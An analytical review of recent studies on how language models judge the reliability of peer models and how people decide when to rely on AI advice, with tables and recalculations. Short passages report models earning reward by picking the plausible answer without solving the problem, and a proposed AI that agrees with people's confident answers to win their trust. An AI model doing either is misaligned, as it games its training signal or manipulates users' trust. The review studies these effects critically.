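Zhou and colleagues then gave the trained models two kinds of question that had not appeared in training. In the first kind, the peer with the perfect record was wrong on the current question and the other peer was right. In the second, both peers were wrong. The table shows accuracy when the models saw only the peers' answers. "Alone" means the same model trained without peers.

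| | Alone | One peer right, as in training | Roles swapped | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 64.9% | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama, mathematics | 37.8% | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen, programming | 63.5% | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| Llama, programming | 43.2% | 59.5% | 51.4% | 5.4% |

A model that always followed the peer with the better record would have scored 100% before the swap and 0% after it. The actual changes were small, and one score rose, so the models made little or no use of the record. All the mathematics scores are multiples of 1/37, which suggests that the test had only 37 questions. Qwen's fall of 10.8 points would then be a difference of four questions.

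The fall from 73.0% to 5.4% is far too large to be due to chance. Qwen could solve about 65% of these problems when trained alone, but with two wrong peers it solved almost none. Accuracy fell less when Qwen also saw the peers' reasoning, but it still dropped from 86.5% to 48.7%.

The training probably caused much of this. During training, one of the two answers shown was always right, so the model could earn its reward by picking the more plausible one without solving the problem. Larger models without this training lost much less in a later test with four wrong peers. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 77.5% to 57.5% and GPT-5-mini from 87.5% to 77.5%. These losses are still substantial, and a model's peers are all wrong fairly often because their errors are correlated.

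### Profiling the peers before seeing the question

The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose splits the task into two stages:

1. The model sees only the log and writes a profile of its peers.
2. It then sees the current question, the peers' current answers and its own profile, but not the log.

Hiding the current question in the first stage stops the model from picking the answer that looks best and then trusting whoever gave it. This helped even without training. On the programming questions, when only the peers' answers were shown, Qwen's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 75.7% and Llama's from 37.8% to 63.5%.

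The researchers also trained the model to end its profile by naming the most trustworthy peer, with a reward of 1 point for a correct name and 0 otherwise. With this reward, Qwen reached 81.1% in mathematics and 89.2% in programming, compared with 75.7% and 77.0% for the two-stage model without it. When the peers also showed their reasoning, it reached 100% on both. The same reward lowered a single-stage model's mathematics score from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers. Using this reward requires knowing which peer is reliable, at least during training.

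The main experiments used four peers, one always right and three always wrong. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Zhou and colleagues trained the two Qwen models and used the others as they were. In these results, the models saw only the peers' current answers:

| | Alone | With peers, no record | With a profile | Named the right peer | With a profile, roles swapped |
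|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU-Pro** | | | | | |
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 96.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 66.7% |
| **GPQA** | | | | | |
| Qwen 3-4B | 55.0% | 47.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
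| Qwen 3-8B | 52.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.5% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 35.0% |

The test sets had only 90 and 40 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Profiles still raised accuracy in nine of the ten rows.

On MMLU-Pro, four of the five models named the reliable peer more than 90% of the time. On GPQA, the two small models did so only 52.5% and 40.0% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They could answer only about half of such questions, which made it hard to judge their peers' answers. But they also seem to have made poor use of the knowledge they had. If the three bad peers always chose different wrong options, a model that is right on 55% of questions would find the reliable peer about 75% of the time by simply counting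 how often each peer matched its own answers over five rounds.

Models that named the right peer did not always answer correctly. GPT-5-mini named the right peer 98.9% of the time on MMLU-Pro but scored only 87.8%. It would have scored at least 98.9% if it had copied the peer it named. Gemini 3 Flash apparently followed its chosen peer much more closely. It gained more when the peer was right and lost more when the roles were swapped, falling from 97.5% to 35.0% on GPQA. Zhou and colleagues take such falls as confirmation that the models use their profiles, but the falls also show that relying on a track record can lower accuracy when a peer changes.

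### Mixed, short and changing records

Few real peers are always right or always wrong. In another version of the experiment, Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the strong peer and three much weaker models as the others. Profiles raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro by an average of 3.5 points across eight models, compared with 7.8 points when the records were perfectly good or bad.

Shortening the log from five rounds to two lowered accuracy by only 2 to 4 points for the three models tested. This is weak evidence about ordinary peers, because two rounds are nearly enough to tell a peer who is always right from one who is always wrong. Even when the correct answers are known, a peer who is right 60% of the time will outscore one who is right 80% of the time in about 14% of five-round logs, and tie in another 21%, if their errors are independent.

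Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, describe a system in which each model receives messages from only a few peers, chosen partly by their past performance and agreement with the majority. They warn that a model that happens to be right early on may gain too much influence while others drop out of the discussion. They suggest sometimes including less trusted peers, much as a bandit algorithm explores.

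The two-stage method is poorly suited to peers whose reliability depends on the topic. The model writes its profile before seeing the question, so it can't tailor the profile to that question. The profile also ends in one name, so the model can't recommend trusting Jack on chemistry and Mary on law. This would be hard to fix without bringing back the shortcut that hiding the question prevents. Zhou and colleagues suggest filling the log with earlier questions that resemble the current one.

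When a trusted peer suddenly fails, it helps if the model has already worked out its own answer. Zhou and colleagues tested this on GPQA questions that all four peers got wrong:

| | No record | With a profile | With a profile and the model's own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.5% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.5% | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 35.0% | 55.0% |

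The profile made all three models worse in this situation. Adding the model's own answer raised two of them above their scores without any record, but Gemini remained well below its score without one.

### Keeping score over 100 rounds

Models might judge their peers better if they learned which ones had been right. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four simulated advisors that made yes-or-no predictions over 100 rounds. In each round, the model made its own prediction and then learned the outcome. The researchers compared the model's regret with that of multiplicative weights, the family of algorithms that includes weighted majority and Hedge.

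DeepSeek-V3 had the whole conversation in its context in every version, and in some versions it also wrote itself a short note after each round. The prompts described the task either as weather forecasting or abstractly. The table shows the average regret over 30 sequences, measured against the best single advisor.

| | Weather, no notes | Weather, notes | Abstract, no notes | Abstract, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
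| One clearly best advisor | 12.7 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| Advisors nearly equal | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| One advisor almost always wrong | 21.9 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 5.0 |

With four advisors and 100 rounds, Hedge guarantees an expected regret of at most about 8.3 on any sequence. Without notes, DeepSeek-V3 did considerably worse than that when one advisor was clearly best, which should be an easy case. It performed about as well as a rule that follows whoever was right in the previous round. Notes helped because the model often used them to tally each advisor's correct answers, without being told to. Even with notes, it did worse than multiplicative weights.

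Qwen-3-14B kept no such tallies, and its notes recorded only which advisors had been right in the latest round. Anand and colleagues gave it these notes as its only memory because the full conversation would not fit. In five of six comparisons, its regret was higher with the notes than with the raw history alone. In the weather version with one clearly best advisor, regret rose from 13.1 with the raw history to 32.0 with the notes.

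Neither model took full advantage of the advisor who was almost always wrong. Doing the opposite of this advisor's advice would have been right about 95% of the time, compared with about 65% for following the best advisor. A model that did this would have had a regret of about −30, but DeepSeek-V3's best result was 5.0, and it never wrote the idea in its notes. The researchers also trained a tiny transformer for this kind of task, with a numerical memory instead of written notes, and it learned to reverse bad advice. Its regret over 1,000 rounds was −21.1, compared with 4.9 for multiplicative weights.

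These results probably understate what language models can do. The researchers did not let the models use extended reasoning or code, and newer models may track their peers' accuracy without being asked. But a system designer has little reason to have a language model do the counting when a few lines of code can do it exactly.

### Debaters who remember earlier debates

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, do leave the counting to a program. Their method, R²-MAD, is for debates in which three models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Each debater has a memory of past debates, including who turned out to be right. Before a new round, the program retrieves debates that resemble the current one. It then rates each peer by:

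confidence = Σ (similarity × correctness) / Σ similarity

Similarity is how closely the peer's current response matches its response in the past debate, and correctness is 1 if that past response was right and 0 if not. Suppose the program retrieves three debates with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the peer was right in the first and third. The peer's confidence score is (0.9 + 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5), or 0.70. The program labels a peer's answer "high confidence" if the score is above 0.55 and "low confidence" if it is below 0.45. The debater sees the labels along with the retrieved debates.

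This allows a peer's rating to change with the topic, which a single name in a profile can't do. However, the retrieval rule may distort the ratings because it favours debates that the debater itself got right, and its peers were probably right more often than usual in those debates too.

The table shows average accuracy over four sets of questions. "Repeated sampling" takes the most common of several answers from one model.

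| | Repeated sampling | Ordinary debate | Memories only | Labels only | Memories and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.3% | 57.1% | 58.5% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 78.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.6% | 48.4% | 49.0% | 48.4% | 50.5% |

The full method beat ordinary debate by 0.9 to 3.6 points, and adding labels to the memories raised scores by 1.2 to 2.2 points. (The 49.0% figure is recalculated from the four scores because the printed average of 47.9% doesn't match them.) The gains may be small partly because the debaters in each test seem to have been copies of the same model. No copy is more skilled than another, so the debaters can learn from the record which kinds of answer tend to be right, but not which debater to trust.

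The method helped more when most of the debaters started out wrong, though most of these debates still ended with a wrong answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, 29.4% of such debates on economics ended with the right answer, compared with 17.6% for ordinary debate. On engineering, the labels reduced the rate at which debaters abandoned a right answer from 41.0% to 25.5% per round.

Jin and colleagues note that the memory needs a signal of who was right in each past debate and stays fixed during use. If the recorded outcomes are wrong, the memory could strengthen a false consensus.

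### Knowing whom to trust in a negotiation

A model may judge its peers well and still make poor use of those judgments. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a negotiation game, where the parties have different goals and a peer can be untrustworthy without being mistaken.

Five language-model agents negotiate a project with five issues, such as budget and location, and four options for each. Each agent privately scores the options and has a minimum total it will accept. The agents take turns proposing a complete deal, and a deal passes if four of the five accept it. If none passes within 15 rounds, the game ends without agreement. One agent secretly wants no agreement, but every game has at least seven deals that would satisfy the other four.

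The same parties play 20 games in a row. After each game, every agent scores its trust in each of the others between 0 and 1, and only these scores carry over to the next game. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of setting the scores. The agent could count good and bad behaviour and let a formula calculate the score, fill in a fixed rubric, or use its own criteria. They ran each version of the 20-game series ten times.

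Agents quickly identified the saboteur with all three methods. In the main setting, where two of the honest parties held out for more than their minimum, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. But seeing the scores did not significantly raise the rate of agreement for either of the two models the researchers focused on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

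Agents did better when the prompt also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes. To separate better use of trust from better trust, the researchers replayed the scores that agents had formed without this guidance and gave them to agents who had it. These are Grok's agreement rates in a second setting with only one hard bargainer:

| How agents set the scores | Scores only | The same scores, with guidance | Guidance from the start |
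|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and a formula | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Fixed rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

The rate was 45.5% without trust scores. Honest parties also gained more from the games when agreement rose, so they weren't just accepting bad deals.

Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as how far a model's rate of agreement with its trust scores falls below the highest rate it could reach under any instructions. Nobody can try every possible instruction, but any instruction that raises the rate gives a minimum for the gap. For Grok in this setting, the minimum was 16.5 to 30.5 points. In the main setting it was 3.5 to 8.0 points, which could be due to chance.

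Some of the improvement may come from the guidance rather than from the information in the scores. Grok reached agreement in 55.5% of games with guidance and random scores. This was not significantly different from the rate without trust, but only 6 to 10.5 points below the rates with replayed scores. The rate was 49.0% with every score fixed at 0.5.

The voting rule explains many of the failures. A deal can survive one rejection, and that vote usually comes from the saboteur, so all four honest parties have to accept. An agent that has identified the saboteur could work out that its own vote is decisive. Yet many good deals failed because one hard bargainer voted no alongside the saboteur, hoping for a better offer later. In the main setting, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and up to 48% of Grok's. In just 0.8% of these cases, the agent recognised in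 its private reasoning that its vote was decisive.

Gemini gained less from trust than Grok did, although it identified the saboteur more reliably when it used its own criteria. When a Gemini hard bargainer's vote blocked such a deal, its reasoning ignored or overrode its trust in the proposer 74% to 94% of the time, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok.

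## Telling people who is more likely to be right

People, like the negotiating agents, can receive a good estimate of whom to trust and still decide badly. They may ignore it, misread it or already know what it shows. A replay test can't detect this because nobody sees the estimate during the test. Researchers have to show the estimate to some people and compare their decisions with those of people who didn't see it. An early experiment by Ma and colleagues covered the whole process, from estimating each person's chance of being right to measuring the effect on decisions.

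### Estimating a person's chance of being right

Participants judged from five facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was a simple statistical model whose stated confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, so its confidence could serve as its decision-level reliability. The participants' own confidence couldn't, because a small preliminary study had found it unrelated to their accuracy. Ma and colleagues estimated each person's reliability in four steps instead:

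1. The person judges 20 cases without help.
2. A program fits a decision tree to the answers and turns it into if-then rules.
3. The person edits any rules that don't reflect how they decided.
4. For each new case, the program finds the ten most similar past cases with known answers and checks how often the person's rules get them right.

The less similar a past case is, the more the program treats it as a coin toss. The estimate is the average over the ten cases of:

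*w* × *correct* + (1 − *w*) × 0.5, where *w* = 2 / (2 + *d*)

Here *d* is the distance between the two cases, and *correct* is 1 if the rules give the right answer and 0 if not. If all ten cases are at distance 1 and the rules get eight right, the estimate is ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.5, or 70%. An AI with 75% confidence would then rank higher, even though the person's rules were right on 80% of the similar cases. The formula pulls only the person's estimate towards 50%, which biases the comparison towards the AI when the person is better than chance.

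In a test with 30 people, the edited rules predicted 80.7% of their later answers. The average estimate for each person had a correlation of 0.48 with that person's accuracy, but this only shows that the method can roughly rank people by overall reliability. A more relevant test used only the cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both. On these cases, following whoever had the higher estimate would have been correct 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for following the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70%. People were right about 70% of the time on average, so the second rule in effect compares the AI with an average person, and using individual estimates instead would have improved accuracy by about ten points.

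### Three ways to use the comparison

The main experiment had 289 participants in five groups. One group worked without the AI, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The "direct display" group also saw two dials with the estimated chances and a sentence on who was more likely to be right.

The other two groups never saw the estimates, but the program used the estimates to decide what to show them. In the "adaptive workflow" group, people had to answer before seeing the AI's answer if the program rated them more likely to be right than the AI. Otherwise, they saw the AI's answer immediately. In the "adaptive recommendation" group, people always saw an explanation of the AI's reasoning, but the program hid the AI's answer if it rated the person more likely to be right.

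| | Accuracy of final decisions | p-value, compared with AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% | |
| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% | |
| Direct display | 75.8% | 0.078 |
| Adaptive workflow | 76.7% | 0.027 |
| Adaptive recommendation | 75.4% | 0.078 |

The AI alone was right on 70% of cases. The adaptive workflow and adaptive recommendation groups accepted fewer of its wrong answers than people who saw only its confidence. The reduction in the direct display group was less certain (p = 0.07). None of the three groups differed detectably from the confidence-only group in how often they accepted right answers.

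These results are encouraging but limited. Only the adaptive workflow's gain in accuracy was statistically significant, and it amounts to about one more right answer in 20. Everyone also judged the same 20 cases, and the evidence about resisting bad advice comes from just the six that the AI got wrong.

It is also unclear how much the estimates contributed. Making people answer first, or hiding the AI's answer, might reduce reliance on bad advice no matter which cases the program chose. A control group that received the same treatment on randomly chosen cases would help show how much the estimates added. The direct display avoids this problem, but only about a third of the people who saw it said they followed whoever had the higher estimate, and a quarter said they ignored the estimates.

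A program might have used them better. People working alone gave the right answer on about 80% of the cases the AI got right. Together with their overall accuracy, this implies that the person and the AI were both right on about 11.2 of the 20 cases and exactly one of them was right on about 6. Choosing correctly on 76.4% of those 6 would bring the total to 15.8 correct answers, or 79%. This figure is rough because the 76.4% comes from a different group of people, but it is higher than any group achieved with the AI's help.

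### Later work on showing confidence

Later studies have cast doubt on the idea that more accurate confidence scores help people decide better. Nalisnick and colleagues describe one experiment in which people tended to do better when the AI's scores were skewed, and another in which scores helped whether or not they were accurate.

One explanation is that a confidence score can be accurate on average but misleading once the person's own knowledge is taken into account. Suppose an AI is right in 70% of the cases where it states 70% confidence. In a third of those cases, the doctor is sure of a different diagnosis, and the AI might be right in only 40% of them. If it is right in 85% of the rest, the average is still 70%, but the score is too high when the doctor has good reason to disagree and too low otherwise. To be more useful, the score would have to be accurate at each level of the doctor's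 own confidence.

Confidence scores also can't help much if people and the AI struggle with the same cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which this overlap kept scores from improving decisions, even though the scores made people accept high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice. It also cites evidence that whether people accept advice depends more on the accuracy they observe than on the AI's stated confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned from experience to adjust for scores that were too high or too low, and even for scores that were higher when the AI was less accurate.

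People seem to weigh their own chances of being right against the AI's. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who believed more strongly that the AI would be right handed it more decisions. In the 206 disagreements analyzed in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), after allowing for which answers were right. This weighing leads to good decisions only if people judge both their own chances and the AI's well.

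### Separating two kinds of loss

The framework of Guo and colleagues separately measures the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it on the wrong cases.

Suppose Anna and an AI answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 60 and are right on 50 of those. They disagree on 20 routine questions and 20 unusual ones, and a careful person could tell the two kinds apart. The AI is right on 16 of the routine questions and 6 of the unusual ones, and Anna is right on the rest. She follows the AI on 15 routine and 10 unusual questions, but can't tell which questions of each kind it gets right. The table compares the number of right answers she can expect with the number expected from other ways of using the same advice.

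| | Follows AI on routine questions | Follows AI on unusual questions | Final answers matching AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Anna's own answer | 0 | 0 | 60 | 68 |
| Always the AI's answer | 20 | 20 | 100 | 72 |
| Anna with the AI | 15 | 10 | 85 | 73 |
| Best use of the AI at Anna's rate | 20 | 5 | 85 | 78 |
| Best use of the AI at any rate | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The baseline is 72 right answers, the score of the better fixed policy, and the benchmark is 80, so using the advice well could add eight. Anna scores 73, a gain of one. She loses two answers by following the AI too often (80 − 78) and five by following it on the wrong questions (78 − 73). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the possible gain of eight, so her reliance loss is 25% and her discrimination loss is 62.5%.

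This team does better than either Anna or the AI alone, so it is a success by the usual standard. The breakdown shows that it could do much better still, mainly if Anna learned to recognise the unusual questions.

Anna's rate of agreement with the AI would not show this. Her final answers match the AI's on 85 questions, and they would still match on 85 if she followed it equally often but on the best choice of questions, which would get her five more right. On 60 of the 85, she would have given the same answer without the AI. A display that persuaded her to always follow the AI would raise agreement to 100% but lower her score to 72. Reported trust has the same weakness, since two people can trust an AI equally and follow it on different questions.

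The benchmark has to reflect what a person could know when deciding. If it were a decider with hindsight, who would get 90 right, Anna's discrimination loss would rise from 5 answers to 14, even though no available information would have helped her with the extra 9.

Calculating the baseline and benchmark can also show that an experiment has little chance of success. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Because the AI was much better at this than the people, even an ideal decider would have done only slightly better than someone who always followed the AI, and no display could have produced a larger gain.

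Ma and colleagues' experiment doesn't allow an exact breakdown, because the direct display and AI confidence groups didn't record their own answers before seeing the AI's.

### How finely the choice must be calibrated

A program that chooses between a person and an AI can do worse than either, even if its estimates are calibrated, meaning that answers it rates at 60% are right 60% of the time. Suppose half of a clinic's scans are routine and half are unusual:

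| | Routine scans | Unusual scans | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Clinician's accuracy | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Program's estimate for the AI | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Program's estimate for the clinician | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the program's choice | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Accuracy of the best choice | 80% | 50% | 65% |

The program has the AI's accuracy on each kind of scan but only the clinician's average accuracy across all scans. It therefore chooses the AI for routine scans and the clinician for unusual ones, when it should do the opposite.

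Nalisnick and colleagues prove that if such a program's estimates are calibrated within groups of cases, it makes the best choices only if no group mixes cases where the person is the better choice with cases where the AI is. The program doesn't need to know the person's exact chance of being right on each case, but it has to learn every distinction that changes who is better, and an expert's strengths may depend on fine distinctions.

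A program can't tell who is more likely to be right on each case when the person uses information the program can't see. Suppose an AI is right on 75% of a group of cases that look identical in the records. The doctor knows half of these patients well and is right on 90% of them, but she is right on only 50% of the others. Her average is 70%, so the program always chooses the AI and is right on 75%. Choosing the doctor for the patients she knows and the AI for the rest would give 82.5%. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the records don't show which patients she knows well.

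The simplest remedy is to record the missing fact, for example by asking the doctor whether she knows the patient. Combining the doctor's answer with the AI's also helps, because her answer reflects some of what she knows.

Combining a person's and a model's predictions is difficult when both use the same information. Nalisnick and colleagues tested a method that treats the person's and the model's evidence as independent. Their data were 28,997 human classifications of images that the model was also given. The best-calibrated version of the model never gave the best combined predictions, which fits their argument that the method counts shared evidence twice.

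### A live display of the trust gap

The chatbot in *CRiDiT* shows users its running estimates of how much they trust it and how trustworthy it is, along with the gap between the two. It estimates trust mostly from whether users accept its answers and partly from their ratings. If the gap exceeds a small threshold, the screen shows a warning, and the chatbot may also be instructed to correct or explain its answer.

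Fifteen people tried it on hiring, financial and legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. A hidden observer entered the evidence about the chatbot, so the estimate of trustworthiness wasn't automatic. The observer also introduced faults and chose which instructions to send.

The chatbot's starting score was 0.925, taken from the underlying model's MMLU exam result. Users started at 0.658 on average, based on a questionnaire, so every session began in "under-trust" before the chatbot had answered anything. The standard message for this state tells users that they can rely on the system, but a general exam score is a poor reason to say that to someone doing legal work.

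The users' trust score didn't change after 16 of 25 faults. When the system detected over-trust and showed only a warning, the score stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust, but partly by design, because a correction raises the chatbot's own score. The study had no control group and did not test whether the display improved decisions. It did meet its stated purpose of showing that the parts of the system can run together.

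Even with accurate estimates, the gap between two overall scores would not reveal Anna's main problem. If she accepted the AI's answers just as often but chose better which ones to accept, the part of her trust score based on acceptance would stay the same.

### Delegating before seeing the answer

Sometimes people must decide whether to rely on an AI before they see its answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in trivia tournaments with nine teams of experienced players (23 in total) and 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer it. If the answer was wrong, the whole team lost points and could not try that question again. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game, and they did so less often when it had recently been accurate.

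The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by never muting their AIs, and that these teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. However, 73% of mutes came too late. Teams could clearly learn from an AI's record, but never muting is a weak baseline. The AIs were wrong on 29.4% of their attempts and the humans on 20.0%, so some teams might have done as well by muting their AIs from the start. Under Guo and colleagues' standard, good judgement about when to mute should beat both never muting and muting from the start.

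In another part of the game, teams gave their own answer first and then saw the answers, confidence and explanations of two AIs. They missed correct AI suggestions more often (3.9%) than wrong ones misled them (1.7%). When humans and AI disagreed, the AIs' stated confidence was almost useless for deciding who was right. Agreement could also do harm, because when one AI repeated the team's wrong answer, the team failed to use the other AI's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

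### Agreeing with people to earn their trust

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, propose using agreement to make people more willing to accept help. They start from Lu and Yin's finding that people rely less on a model that contradicts them when they feel sure. An AI trained to be right where people are weak may often contradict them elsewhere, so they may ignore it when they need it.

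Amin and colleagues therefore train two models. The "aligned" model imitates people's answers on cases where they tend to be confident, and the "complementary" model is trained to be right where they tend to be unsure. For each case, the program shows the more confident model's answer.

The test used 4,054 images of dogs and everyday objects, and simulated people based on real people's errors and confidence. A simulated person always keeps their own answer when they feel sure. When they feel unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on the cases where they feel sure. For example, if the AI disagrees with them on 30% of those cases, they follow it with 70% probability when unsure.

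| | AI alone | Simulated person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The team that used switching was the most accurate, six points above the standard model. But the switching program alone was right on 82.6% of images, so adding the simulated person lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points. Amin and colleagues stopped training the models early, at about human accuracy, so that people could still contribute. A single fully trained model might have done better than the standard one in the table.

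The simulation can't show how real people would respond, because the simulated people follow the rule that the method exploits. Under that rule, the AI does no harm by agreeing with a confident mistake, since the person would have kept the wrong answer anyway. Results from the trivia teams suggest that such agreement can do harm when a correct suggestion is also available. A team that knows how accurate its model is might also earn trust more honestly by telling people that accuracy, as Lu and Yin did in their second experiment.
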